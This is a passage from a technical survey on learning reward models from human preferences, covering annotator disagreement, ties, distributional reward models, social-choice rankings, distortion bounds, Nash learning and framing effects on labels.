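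*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that when m people label each example, a correctly specified classifier fitted to all the labels converges to scores on the correct scale. Fitting to majority labels instead makes the scores too large by a factor that grows roughly as √m, so going from 4 annotators to 16 roughly doubles the inflation.

Their theory also gives the best argument for majority voting. If the assumed link between scores and votes is wrong, a classifier trained on all labels stops getting better at finding the right side as m grows, while one trained on majority votes keeps improving. The majority in a large group depends mostly on which side annotators are more likely to choose, so an error in the formula for the exact split matters less. However, the theory assumes that all annotators share the same underlying rule and differ only by chance,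 which is closer to label error than to differences in taste.

In tests on preference data, soft labels work better than majority labels for predicting people's opinions. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on MultiPref with each kind of label. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. On PPE-P, a benchmark of people's choices between chatbot answers, the soft-label model scored 0.236 and the majority-label model 0.295, which is worse than always predicting 50%. On RewardBench, where one answer is usually plainly better, the majority-label model had the better score, 0.194 against 0.209, and also ranked more pairs correctly.

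The same study gives some evidence that inflated margins change behaviour. Fang and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses and to train a policy with reinforcement learning, and they used a larger reward model to measure true quality. Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, and the two kinds of label gave similar results. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the margins, and the policy trained with the majority-label model soon got worse, while the one trained with the soft-label model held up better.

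That experiment used one setting of the KL penalty. Doubling every margin has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a developer with majority labels might avoid part of the damage by raising β. But a higher β would shrink all margins alike, including those on pairs where all annotators agree.

### Strength ratings and ties

Many annotation screens also ask how much better the chosen response is. Training can use these ratings to require a larger margin for stronger preferences, with the loss −log σ(m − k) and a larger k for "much better" than for "slightly better". This needs only one annotator per pair. But a strong preference doesn't imply agreement, since some pairs have significant preferences on both sides. Suppose 70% of annotators strongly prefer A, 30% strongly prefer B, and k is 1 for both groups. Compared with k = 0, the best margin rises from 0.85 to about 1.43 and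 the predicted preference for A rises from 70% to 81%, so using strength ratings this way adds to the overconfidence on such pairs.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats ratings as ordered categories, so the model learns to predict "slightly better" as a separate outcome. The resulting reward model was better calibrated, and less confident when preferences were subtle or ambiguous. This helps when two responses are close, but a single annotator's rating cannot show that a pair divides people into two groups with strong opposing preferences.

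Where nobody collected ratings, a small model can estimate how clear each pair is. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* trains such a model on part of the human labels, uses it to label the remaining pairs, and weights each pair by 2q − 1, where q is the probability the model assigns to its chosen label. A prediction of 70% gets a weight of 0.4, and one of 50% gets a weight of 0. Judged by a reward model, the method with human labels for 20% of the data beat DPO with human labels for all of it. But the weights reduce the influence of contested pairs only if the small model is unsure about them, and the reward models Zhang and colleagues tested were confident about such pairs.

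Binary labels also lose information about ties. Developers often discard tied pairs, as Meta did with similar responses when it trained Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show why in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They generated 32 translations of each sentence, then used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in quality as a tied pair with a nominal winner. Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO kept the policy closer to its reference but made its translations worse. If preferences on a tied pair are evenly split, the correct margin is zero, so the pair mostly keeps the policy from moving away from its reference.

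They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that allow ties. In the first, by Rao and Kupper, a response wins only if it is ahead by more than a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(m − α), P(B wins) = σ(−m − α), P(tie) = the rest

Chen, Yang and colleagues set α to log 3, about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25%. The second model, by Davidson, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. With either model, a pair labelled a tie pulls the margin towards zero, and adding tied pairs no longer hurt performance.

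These methods need a tie option on the annotator's screen, or some substitute for it. The experiments used automatic scores to decide what counted as a tie, so they didn't test how well the methods work with ties that people mark themselves. A tie is also different from a split between annotators. If half of the annotators firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting margin is zero, and the Rao–Kupper model with this α then predicts that half of them will call it a tie, even though none of them did.

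### Predicting a mean and a variance

A reward model that gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation s can represent the difference. The mean stands for how much people like the response overall, and the standard deviation for how far they differ. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the gap between two responses is normally distributed with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

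where the correlation ρ rises with the share of annotators who declared a tie. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a significant one. Training fits the predicted shares of these five outcomes to the annotators' actual answers.

Two pairs can both have a mean gap of zero but different standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the gap is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call the pair a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will, while 23% will significantly prefer one response and 23% the other. A Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish the two pairs because it gives both a margin of zero.

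On MultiPref, this model detected sharply contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615, against 0.458 for the Bradley–Terry model with majority labels. This is the 0.16 gain that Zhang and colleagues report, and accuracy was almost the same, at 66.4% against 66.3%. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.648. This model flags a response as divisive if it gives high probability to both a 1 and a 5.

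The gain looks larger than it is because the baseline was below chance. Nemotron's 0.400 becomes 0.600 if we read its large margins as a sign of disagreement. An AUROC of 0.615 means that the model ranks a contested pair above an uncontested one about 62 times in 100, while guessing would get 50. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.08 either way because the MultiPref test has perhaps 55 sharply contested pairs. The model could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too weak to replace the annotators.

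Such models need more than a record of which response won. If scores are normally distributed, the probability that A beats B is Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ), where μ and s are each response's mean and standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues note that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot fix the scale. Zhang and colleagues' boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 do fix it, which may be one reason an earlier version that used only wins and losses did worse, with an accuracy of 53.3% and an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref. The scale matters in reinforcement learning because the policy is optimized against the means, and doubling them is equivalent to halving β. That may be why Fang and colleagues' policy also degraded quickly with a mean-and-variance model trained on choices alone.

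Their solution is to also ask whether each response, judged on its own, is better than a low standard and whether it is better than a high one. If the standards are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judgements place a response above the low standard and 50% above the high one, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2.

Existing datasets rarely contain such judgements, so Fang and colleagues derived them from the scores of another reward model or a DeepSeek language model. The proof concerns the spread of people's opinions, which a single score per response from one model does not measure. The labels do add that model's estimate of quality. With MultiPref and DeepSeek's labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% for the soft-label Bradley–Terry model to 80.4%, while on PPE-P it fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the stronger judge rather than from a better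 account of disagreement. The researchers also dropped every pair with a tied vote, which removed the most contested pairs from training.

### Choosing an answer when people disagree

An assistant still has to reply, and the more popular of two answers is the same whether the reward model predicts that 70% or 95% of people prefer it. This objection is sound when there are only two possible answers and nothing is known about the user. If 70% of people prefer one answer, always giving that answer satisfies 70% of them, while giving each answer in proportion to its votes satisfies only 58% (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

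Overestimating the probability that a user will prefer an answer can lead a model to make the wrong choice when it could ask a clarifying question instead. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 to the user, a bad one is worth 0, and the model's best guess has a 70% chance of being good. Answering at once is then worth 0.7 on average. If asking reveals what the user wants but reduces the value by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9, so it is the better choice. A model that puts the probability at 95% would estimate the value of answering at once as 0.95 and would not ask.

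Whether the model should ask the user a clarifying question depends on why annotators disagree, which cannot be read from the vote share. A question is suitable when the request has two readings. If annotators disagree about length, a short answer with an offer of more may be enough. If they disagree about whether to refuse a dangerous request, the user's wishes cannot settle it, and the developer needs a policy, such as refusing whenever a substantial minority of annotators would refuse. Knowing that 70% of annotators preferred one response does not settle how much weight the other 30% should have, which is harder to decide when the minority is an identifiable group.

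Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep that decision separate from the estimate. They train several reward models so that the share of models preferring A matches the share of annotators who do, and derive a policy from each. A developer can then show the user several answers, pick the policy that fits the user's stated preference, or choose a policy at random for each request. They recommend the random choice for creative work, where variety has value that the 58% figure doesn't capture. The method needs vote shares but no annotator identities, but it cannot recover who held which views because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same shares.

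Fang and colleagues tried a more cautious rule, which scores a response by a low percentile of its predicted distribution instead of its mean. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 then ranks below one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, because fewer people would strongly dislike the second. In their tests, responses chosen using lower percentiles scored higher on the larger reward model. But the rule works against any answer that some people love and others hate, a drawback that the larger model's scores may not reflect.

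Current evaluation methods can discourage all of these alternatives. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref pairs with a widely used prompt, and it declared a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed. On a separate set of underspecified requests, a judge scored answers that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions 6.94. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, they found six unclear prompts where a model had asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost in five. Six cases are a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the scores. A developer who used such a judge to label training pairs would teach the policy not to ask for clarification.

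## Preferences that depend on hidden context

A vote share records how many people prefer a response, but not what they have in common or how much they would gain. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so their feedback trains the chatbot to leave it out. This saves the majority a little time, but some of the other users never learn how they could pay for college.

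Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from response A, which skips the grant, and 40% gain 10 from response B, which explains it. Each user gains nothing from the other response and chooses the one that benefits them. The preference probability for A is 0.6, so the learned margin is log(1.5), or about 0.41 in favour of A. The average benefit across all users is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^10, or about 58, and the policy then gives A about 98% of the time. Training therefore lowers the average benefit from 2.3 to 0.66.

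The reward model in this example correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer A, so it is not overconfident, and more labels would not change the prediction. Part of the harm comes from the score, which reflects how many people prefer each response but not how much they benefit. The rest comes from the low β, which turns a 60% preference for A into a policy that produces A 98% of the time. Raising β to 1 lowers that share to 60% and raises the average benefit to 1.96, but this is still worse than no training because the margin favors A, which has the lower average benefit.

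*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this amplification "preference collapse". It proposes a regulariser based on the negative logarithm of the policy's own probabilities, which makes the policy give responses in the proportions the reward model predicts, or 60% A and 40% B in the college example. This removes the amplification, but the policy still gives B no more often than B's share of the vote.

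### Ranking by average win rate

With two responses, the learned score follows the majority. With three or more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a person prefers the response to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule of the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, every response y satisfies

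average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y over z)

where z is a response drawn from the comparison source. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. This holds whether or not the Bradley–Terry model fits the population.

The result assumes unlimited comparisons, a network that can give each response any score, and a finite minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. Real networks share parameters between responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a linear final layer on fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. If developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority.

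A counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that the Borda count, which ranks responses by average win rate, can disagree with both majority preference and average benefit. Response *a* gives 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, *b* gives 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and *c* gives everyone 2. The average benefits are 6, 2.8 and 2. People prefer *a* to *b* and *a* to *c* by 60% to 40%, and *b* to *c* by 90% to 10%. Although *a* is best on both measures, *b* gets the highest fitted score because its average win rate is 65%, against 60% for *a*. The fitted scores imply that only 46% of people prefer *a* to *b*. Majority labels would have led to a better choice in this case.

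Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as a rule that rewards broad acceptability. This can protect a minority from a response that a narrow majority likes and everyone else hates. The usual criticism is that it favours bland responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it tends to underweight extreme benefits and harms, but warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

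*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) illustrates the bland outcome with three equally common types of reader. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. Short and long summaries each have an average benefit of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. Under the noisy choices the paper assumes, medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either rival. If readers always chose the summary they liked better, medium ones would win two thirds of these comparisons, and a policy trained from a uniform reference at β = 0.1 would write medium summaries 99.8% of the time.

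### Changing the ranking by changing the comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model usually doesn't fit preferences that come from a mixture of groups. When it doesn't fit, DPO and RLHF depend on the source of the comparison responses, even with unlimited data. They avoid this dependence, which earlier looked like a weakness of IPO, only if the model fits.

Adding near-duplicate responses can change which response ranks first. In the example with a, b and c, adding two paraphrases of b to the comparisons puts a on top, because a beats the paraphrases while b only ties with them. Language models produce many wordings of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in a dataset may reflect little more than how the developer sampled it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but it requires choosing how to measure similarity.

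Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated benefits for groups with different political leanings, then varied how often each answer option appeared in hypothetical comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136, but it never changed the ranking for the remaining 80%. Survey options are very different from chatbot responses, and the estimates depend on an assumed link between answers and benefits, but the groups and their disagreements were real.

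Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average benefit if hidden context only adds variation to each response's benefit that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for all of them, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. Passing moods might behave roughly like this, but income in the college example does not, because it affects the two responses differently.

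In general, no method can recover average benefits from anonymous choices. Suppose that in one population, half of users gain 3 units of benefit from choosing one response over another, and half lose 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3. If people always choose the response that benefits them more, both populations split 50 to 50, yet the average effect is a gain of 1 in the first and a loss of 1 in the second.

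### Helpfulness labels and harmlessness labels

The hidden context may also be the instructions given to annotators. Anthropic collected one set of comparisons by asking which response was more helpful and another by asking which was less harmful, and developers often combine the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 2 7B on each set and on both together. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one that complied.

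The researchers found the goal easier to infer from the original data than they had expected. Most prompts in the helpfulness set were innocent requests, while those in the harmlessness set were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the combined reward model could infer from the prompt which goal applied. To hide the goal, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite goal. The new labels were also noisy, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotator only 63% of the time when both judged by the same goal. The experiment therefore shows the effect a hidden goal can have, but overstates the problem in the original dataset.

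Distributional preference learning, their proposed remedy, gives each response a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, as in the models of annotator disagreement. The other predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. For each label, the loss is the negative log of the probability that a score drawn at random for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response, with ties counting half. The spread should reflect hidden context, so it should remain no matter how many labels are collected.

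The researchers ranked responses by the mean and also by the first percentile. The first-percentile rule is cautious, like the one Fang and colleagues tried, and penalises a response that scores badly under either goal. In the table, helpfulness accuracy is the share of held-out helpfulness pairs that the model ranks as the annotators did.

| Reward model and training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Helpfulness accuracy |
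|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, combined, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, combined, by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, combined, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, combined, by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

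The ten-score model's improvement over the standard model, from 47 bad rankings to 25, is fairly convincing. The other version made only nine fewer than the standard model, which could be chance. When both versions ranked by their means, they did slightly worse than the standard model, so the whole benefit came from the cautious rule. The experiment tested only reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

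The method detected hidden context as intended. In the version that uses means and standard deviations, the text explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combined set. In the ten-score version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer could treat a drop like this as a warning that two datasets follow different instructions. Where the dataset records the goal, it is simpler to train a separate reward model for each goal and decide openly how to combine them.

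Caution would not have helped the college applicants. Some users get nothing from A and some get nothing from B, so the first percentile of benefit is zero for both. The loss also draws the two scores independently, which ignores how each user's benefits from A and B are related. Even with the true distribution of benefits for each response, independent draws would give A a 48% chance of winning, although 60% of people choose it. The model would have to get the benefits wrong to fit the labels.

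In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize the distributions for ignoring that the same annotator has the same hidden context every time. They think this matters mainly for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, and not for choosing a single chatbot response. The college example suggests that it can matter for single responses too.

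### How much average benefit can be lost

People who always choose the option that benefits them more give the same label whether the gain is small or large. If their choices are noisy, the vote share partly reflects the size of the gains. Suppose each college applicant follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing A with probability σ(benefit of A − benefit of B). Then 73% of the well-off applicants choose A and nearly all the others choose B, so B wins with 56% of the vote. If everyone were twice as sensitive to benefits, A would win again, with 53%.

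Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average benefit a training method can lose in this setting. They scale benefits from 0 to 1 and multiply them by a number λ, the same for everyone, that measures how strongly differences in benefit affect people's choices. (They call this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the best average benefit available to any policy within a given KL distance of the reference policy, divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves this best average benefit. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons and takes the worst case over all populations.

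If each person provides one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

This equals 1.08 at λ = 1, 2.5 at λ = 5 and 5 at λ = 10. The proof uses a population whose votes don't reveal the best response. At λ = 10, for example, 4.8% of people gain 1 from one special response and nothing from any other, while everyone else gains 0.01 from each response except the special one. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, although the special response has five times the average benefit of the others. A method given only anonymous votes can do no better than guess which response is best.

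If nothing limits how far the policy can move from the reference, RLHF and DPO select the response with the highest Borda count. Their distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, which is 25 at λ = 10, and at least about λ when λ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially in λ under a KL limit.

Their construction uses three responses, a, b and c. For example, suppose that at λ = 10 nearly everyone gains 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b, while one person in a thousand gains 1 from b and nothing from the others. The comparisons contain c about 10,000 times as often as a or b, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on their comparisons with c. Because of the few people who benefit from b, it is preferred to c 0.10% of the time, while a is preferred to c only 0.06% of the time. The reward model therefore scores b above a.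 Suppose also that the reference policy gives a and b equally often and practically never gives c, and that the KL limit allows the trained policy to give only a or only b. RLHF then produces a policy that gives only b, although a has a hundred times the average benefit.

### The 2026 reply

In that example, the reference policy almost never gives the response that dominates the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. The paper analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, which keeps learned scores within a fixed range. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. In a regime the paper calls representative, the distortion grows as λB, apart from logarithmic factors. If the comparisons come from the reference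 policy, it grows as λ, the best possible order.

The large loss in the numerical example depends on a very large mismatch. Nearly everyone likes c, and if the reference policy gives it just once in a billion responses, RLHF can use part of its KL allowance to give it more often. The best policy's advantage then shrinks from a factor of about 100 to about 2. The paper's ICML 2026 summary describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

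The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allow comparisons from any source and leave open what happens when they come from the reference policy. Oko and colleagues answer that question and add clipping. A developer who collects comparisons of the model's own responses just before preference training is close to the favourable case, but one who downloads comparisons of other models' responses may not be.

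The guarantees in both papers require noisy choices. In the original college example, RLHF would still learn to favour A even if the comparisons came straight from the reference policy, because people who always choose what benefits them have an infinite λ, and neither guarantee is useful at that value. How reassuring these theorems are therefore depends on how closely real choices track the size of the benefit, which the theorems take as given.

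### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback skips the score and compares policies directly. Let P(π over π′) be the probability that a random person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The method looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its most dangerous opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Developers approximate it through self-play, training the policy against responses from its own earlier versions.

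In the example with a, b and c, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives a, because a beats both b and c. If three majorities of equal size instead form a cycle, no set of scores can fit them, and Nash learning gives each response a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning attains the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, whatever the comparison source, reference policy or KL limit. The proof uses the fact that no permitted policy, not even the one with the highest average benefit, beats the Nash solution. If each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model with λ = 10, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons with another must have at least a fifth of the other's average benefit.

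That guarantee is limited because Nash learning still favors the majority's choice. In the original college example, it gives A every time without a KL penalty. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, it gives A 73% of the time, compared with 98% under RLHF. The figure is lower because Nash learning weighs the penalty against win rates, as IPO does, and IPO gives the same 73% for this pair. At a low enough β, all three methods almost always give A, despite the minority's preference for B.

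Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies of a response do not affect the Nash solution, but near-copies can, however similar they are. The method also requires a preference probability for every pair of responses that competing policies might give. These probabilities are hard to estimate from sparse comparisons.

### Training one policy with annotator information

Shirali and colleagues train directly on comparisons, as DPO does, but aim for the highest average benefit. They assume people fall into types, each with its own Bradley–Terry model. If Δ is a type's benefit from response A minus its benefit from response B, the share of people who choose A is the average of σ(Δ). DPO in effect treats this share as σ(average Δ), which can be badly wrong when types disagree strongly.

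In the college example with noisy choices, the average Δ is −3.4, so DPO's formula would predict that 3% choose A, when 44% do. Trained on the 44%, DPO infers a margin of only about 0.25 in favour of B instead of 3.4. The proposed correction adds a term for the variance of Δ:

share choosing A ≈ σ(average Δ) + ½ · σ″(average Δ) · variance of Δ

Here σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. With the variance of 29 in this example, the corrected formula gives 46%. This is close to 44% partly by luck, since the approximation can fail when people's preferences differ this much.

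A developer cannot learn the variance from anonymous labels alone, but can learn it from pairs of labels given by the same person. If people who choose A in one comparison tend to make similar choices in others, the differences between people are stable and cannot be just noise. The developer would only need to record which two labels belong together, not who gave them. In a small simulation with three types, plain DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards the two peaks with the highest average benefit.

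With more information, exact learning becomes possible, at a price. Suppose the developer collects one label from every type for each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. If preferences follow individual Bradley–Terry models, the odds of unanimous agreement on A, as against B, are

exp( sum of Δ over all types )

Dividing the log-odds by the number of types gives the average benefit difference, which DPO can learn with a small change to its loss. Shirali and colleagues prove that this method is consistent, meaning it finds the best policy as data grow without limit.

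If the college applicants fall into five equal types, three that gain 1 from A and two that gain 10 from B, the sum of Δ is 3 − 20 = −17. Dividing by five gives −3.4, the correct average. But all five types agree on only 1.9% of pairs, so the method discards more than 98% of the data. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the probabilities the policy and its reference assign to them must ignore every pair on which types disagree.

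The researchers tested the unanimous-label method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy ranked 71.7% of test pairs in the order of true average benefit, compared with 67.4% for plain DPO. For reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. The test avoided the method's main cost because the labels were simulated. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing labels until all three types agreed, which would be very expensive with real people.

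Their more practical suggestion is to train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, relabel the data with the averages and run ordinary DPO. This uses all the labels but requires the types to be known and their scores to be on the same scale. A Bradley–Terry score reflects both how consistently people choose and how much they care, so if one type labels carelessly, its margins shrink and its interests count for less in the average. The method therefore relies heavily on the assumption that all types choose with equal consistency, as do the distortion theorems.

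### Different responses for different people

A single policy for all users is a poor compromise if the assistant can find out what each user needs. In the college example, giving A to the 60% and B to the 40% yields an average benefit of 4.6, which is more than giving everyone A or everyone B.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap, as low-income and first-year students do. With a separate policy for each group, it would be unclear which to use for someone in two groups, and training one for every combination could require up to 2^K policies for K groups. The algorithm keeps one set of response probabilities per group, blends those of the user's groups and updates them from a single comparison. Within each group, it guarantees the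 best possible distortion, and a distortion close to 1 if members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows.

The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended texts, and the training comparisons were simulated from the ratings. The system also needs every user's group memberships when it answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody listed.

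Other methods infer the groups. Halpern and colleagues describe models that represent each person by a few hidden numbers, or by a weighting of shared reward functions, and estimate these from a handful of that person's choices. The models need several choices per person because, with only one from each, a population of indifferent people looks the same as one that is evenly split. Under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of types. The developer can then choose between maximising the average and protecting the worst-off.

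Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues search for a set of reward functions or policies without knowing who gave each preference. Their algorithm starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded preferences in random order. At each preference, it drops the candidates that disagree, unless all of them do, and it stops when one candidate remains or the preferences run out. Repeating this with new orders produces a varied pool, which the algorithm perturbs slightly before the next round. Minority views can survive in some candidates because a preference that comes late in one order may come early in another. However, the supporting theorem assumes noiseless labels. Mistaken labels also contradict the majority, and the method has no direct way to tell them from the views of a small group.

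Personal data can also mislead when users write their own prompts, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer answers full of technical terms. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, and a patient who asks one would then get an answer written for a doctor. Recording who is an expert solves this only if the data also include patients judging answers to specialised questions. Developers can collect such judgements by assigning some prompts at random instead of having users judge only answers to their own prompts.

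## Judgements shaped by how the question is asked

Since the 1960s, survey researchers and psychologists have disputed the assumption that people have a preference before anyone asks for it. RLHF and DPO rely on this assumption because they treat a label as a measurement of an existing preference. A patient and a doctor may want different answers, but each is assumed to have had a preference before being asked.

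Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues their answers changed so much that they looked almost random. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and answered only because an interviewer had asked. He later called such answers non-attitudes. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans held true attitudes. It argues that a person's answers can vary over time even when they reflect a real attitude.

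Repeating a question does not easily show whether people mismarked their answers or had no firm preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties, we would see this rate if everyone had a firm preference but marked the answer they did not prefer 20% of the time. We would also see it if people had a firm preference on 36% of pairs, which they always marked correctly, and chose at random on the other 64%. A third round would not distinguish the two cases, because all three answers would agree 52% of the time in both. With four rounds, all the answers would agree 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

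More labels or a corrected loss can recover the preference in the first case, but nearly two thirds of the pairs in the second case have no preference to recover.

### Preferences made on the spot

Constructed preferences, which people form while answering, are less stable than firm preferences but not random. Simon (2008) cites earlier researchers who compared preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, meaning that people build them rather than uncover them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes evidence that equivalent ways of asking produce different orderings. For example, someone may choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. *CogBias* (2026) reports that reviews of the human research found moderate framing effects and that language models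 show comparable ones, so AI judges are susceptible too.

Such effects can make a policy brittle. Suppose 70% of people choose answer A over answer B when asked which is more helpful, but only 45% do when asked which they would rather receive. Nobody has made a mistake, and the Bradley–Terry model fits each result exactly, with reward margins of 0.85 and −0.20. If the policy starts out giving A and B equally often and β is 0.1, training on answers to the first question makes it give A more than 99.9% of the time, while training on answers to the second reduces this to 12%.

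The presentation of the answers can matter as much as the question. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists a response's opening words, length and formatting as known influences on people's judgements, and adds that people may trust a faster response more. The text doesn't show how fast a response was, so a reward model trained on these judgements could learn to favour the faster chatbot's style instead.

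An annotator's physical state and earlier choices may also affect their judgements. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal change how people weigh risk and delay. It also describes how choosing something can make people value it more, mostly when they were unsure beforehand. It is less clear how far these findings apply to comparing chatbot answers. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question.

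Average preferences can still look very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected judgements on where to place advertisements in chatbot responses and repeatedly split them into random halves. The two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the judgements were not purely random, but it is no evidence against wording effects, because the screen was the same for both halves and any effect it had would appear in both.

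### Repeated and reworded items

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable judgements in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

The PRISM analysis began with 683 cases in which one person had rated responses to two very similar prompts. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because the responses often differed too. The prompts were identical in 135 cases, but the responses were identical in only 65, and in 44 of those the same model produced both.

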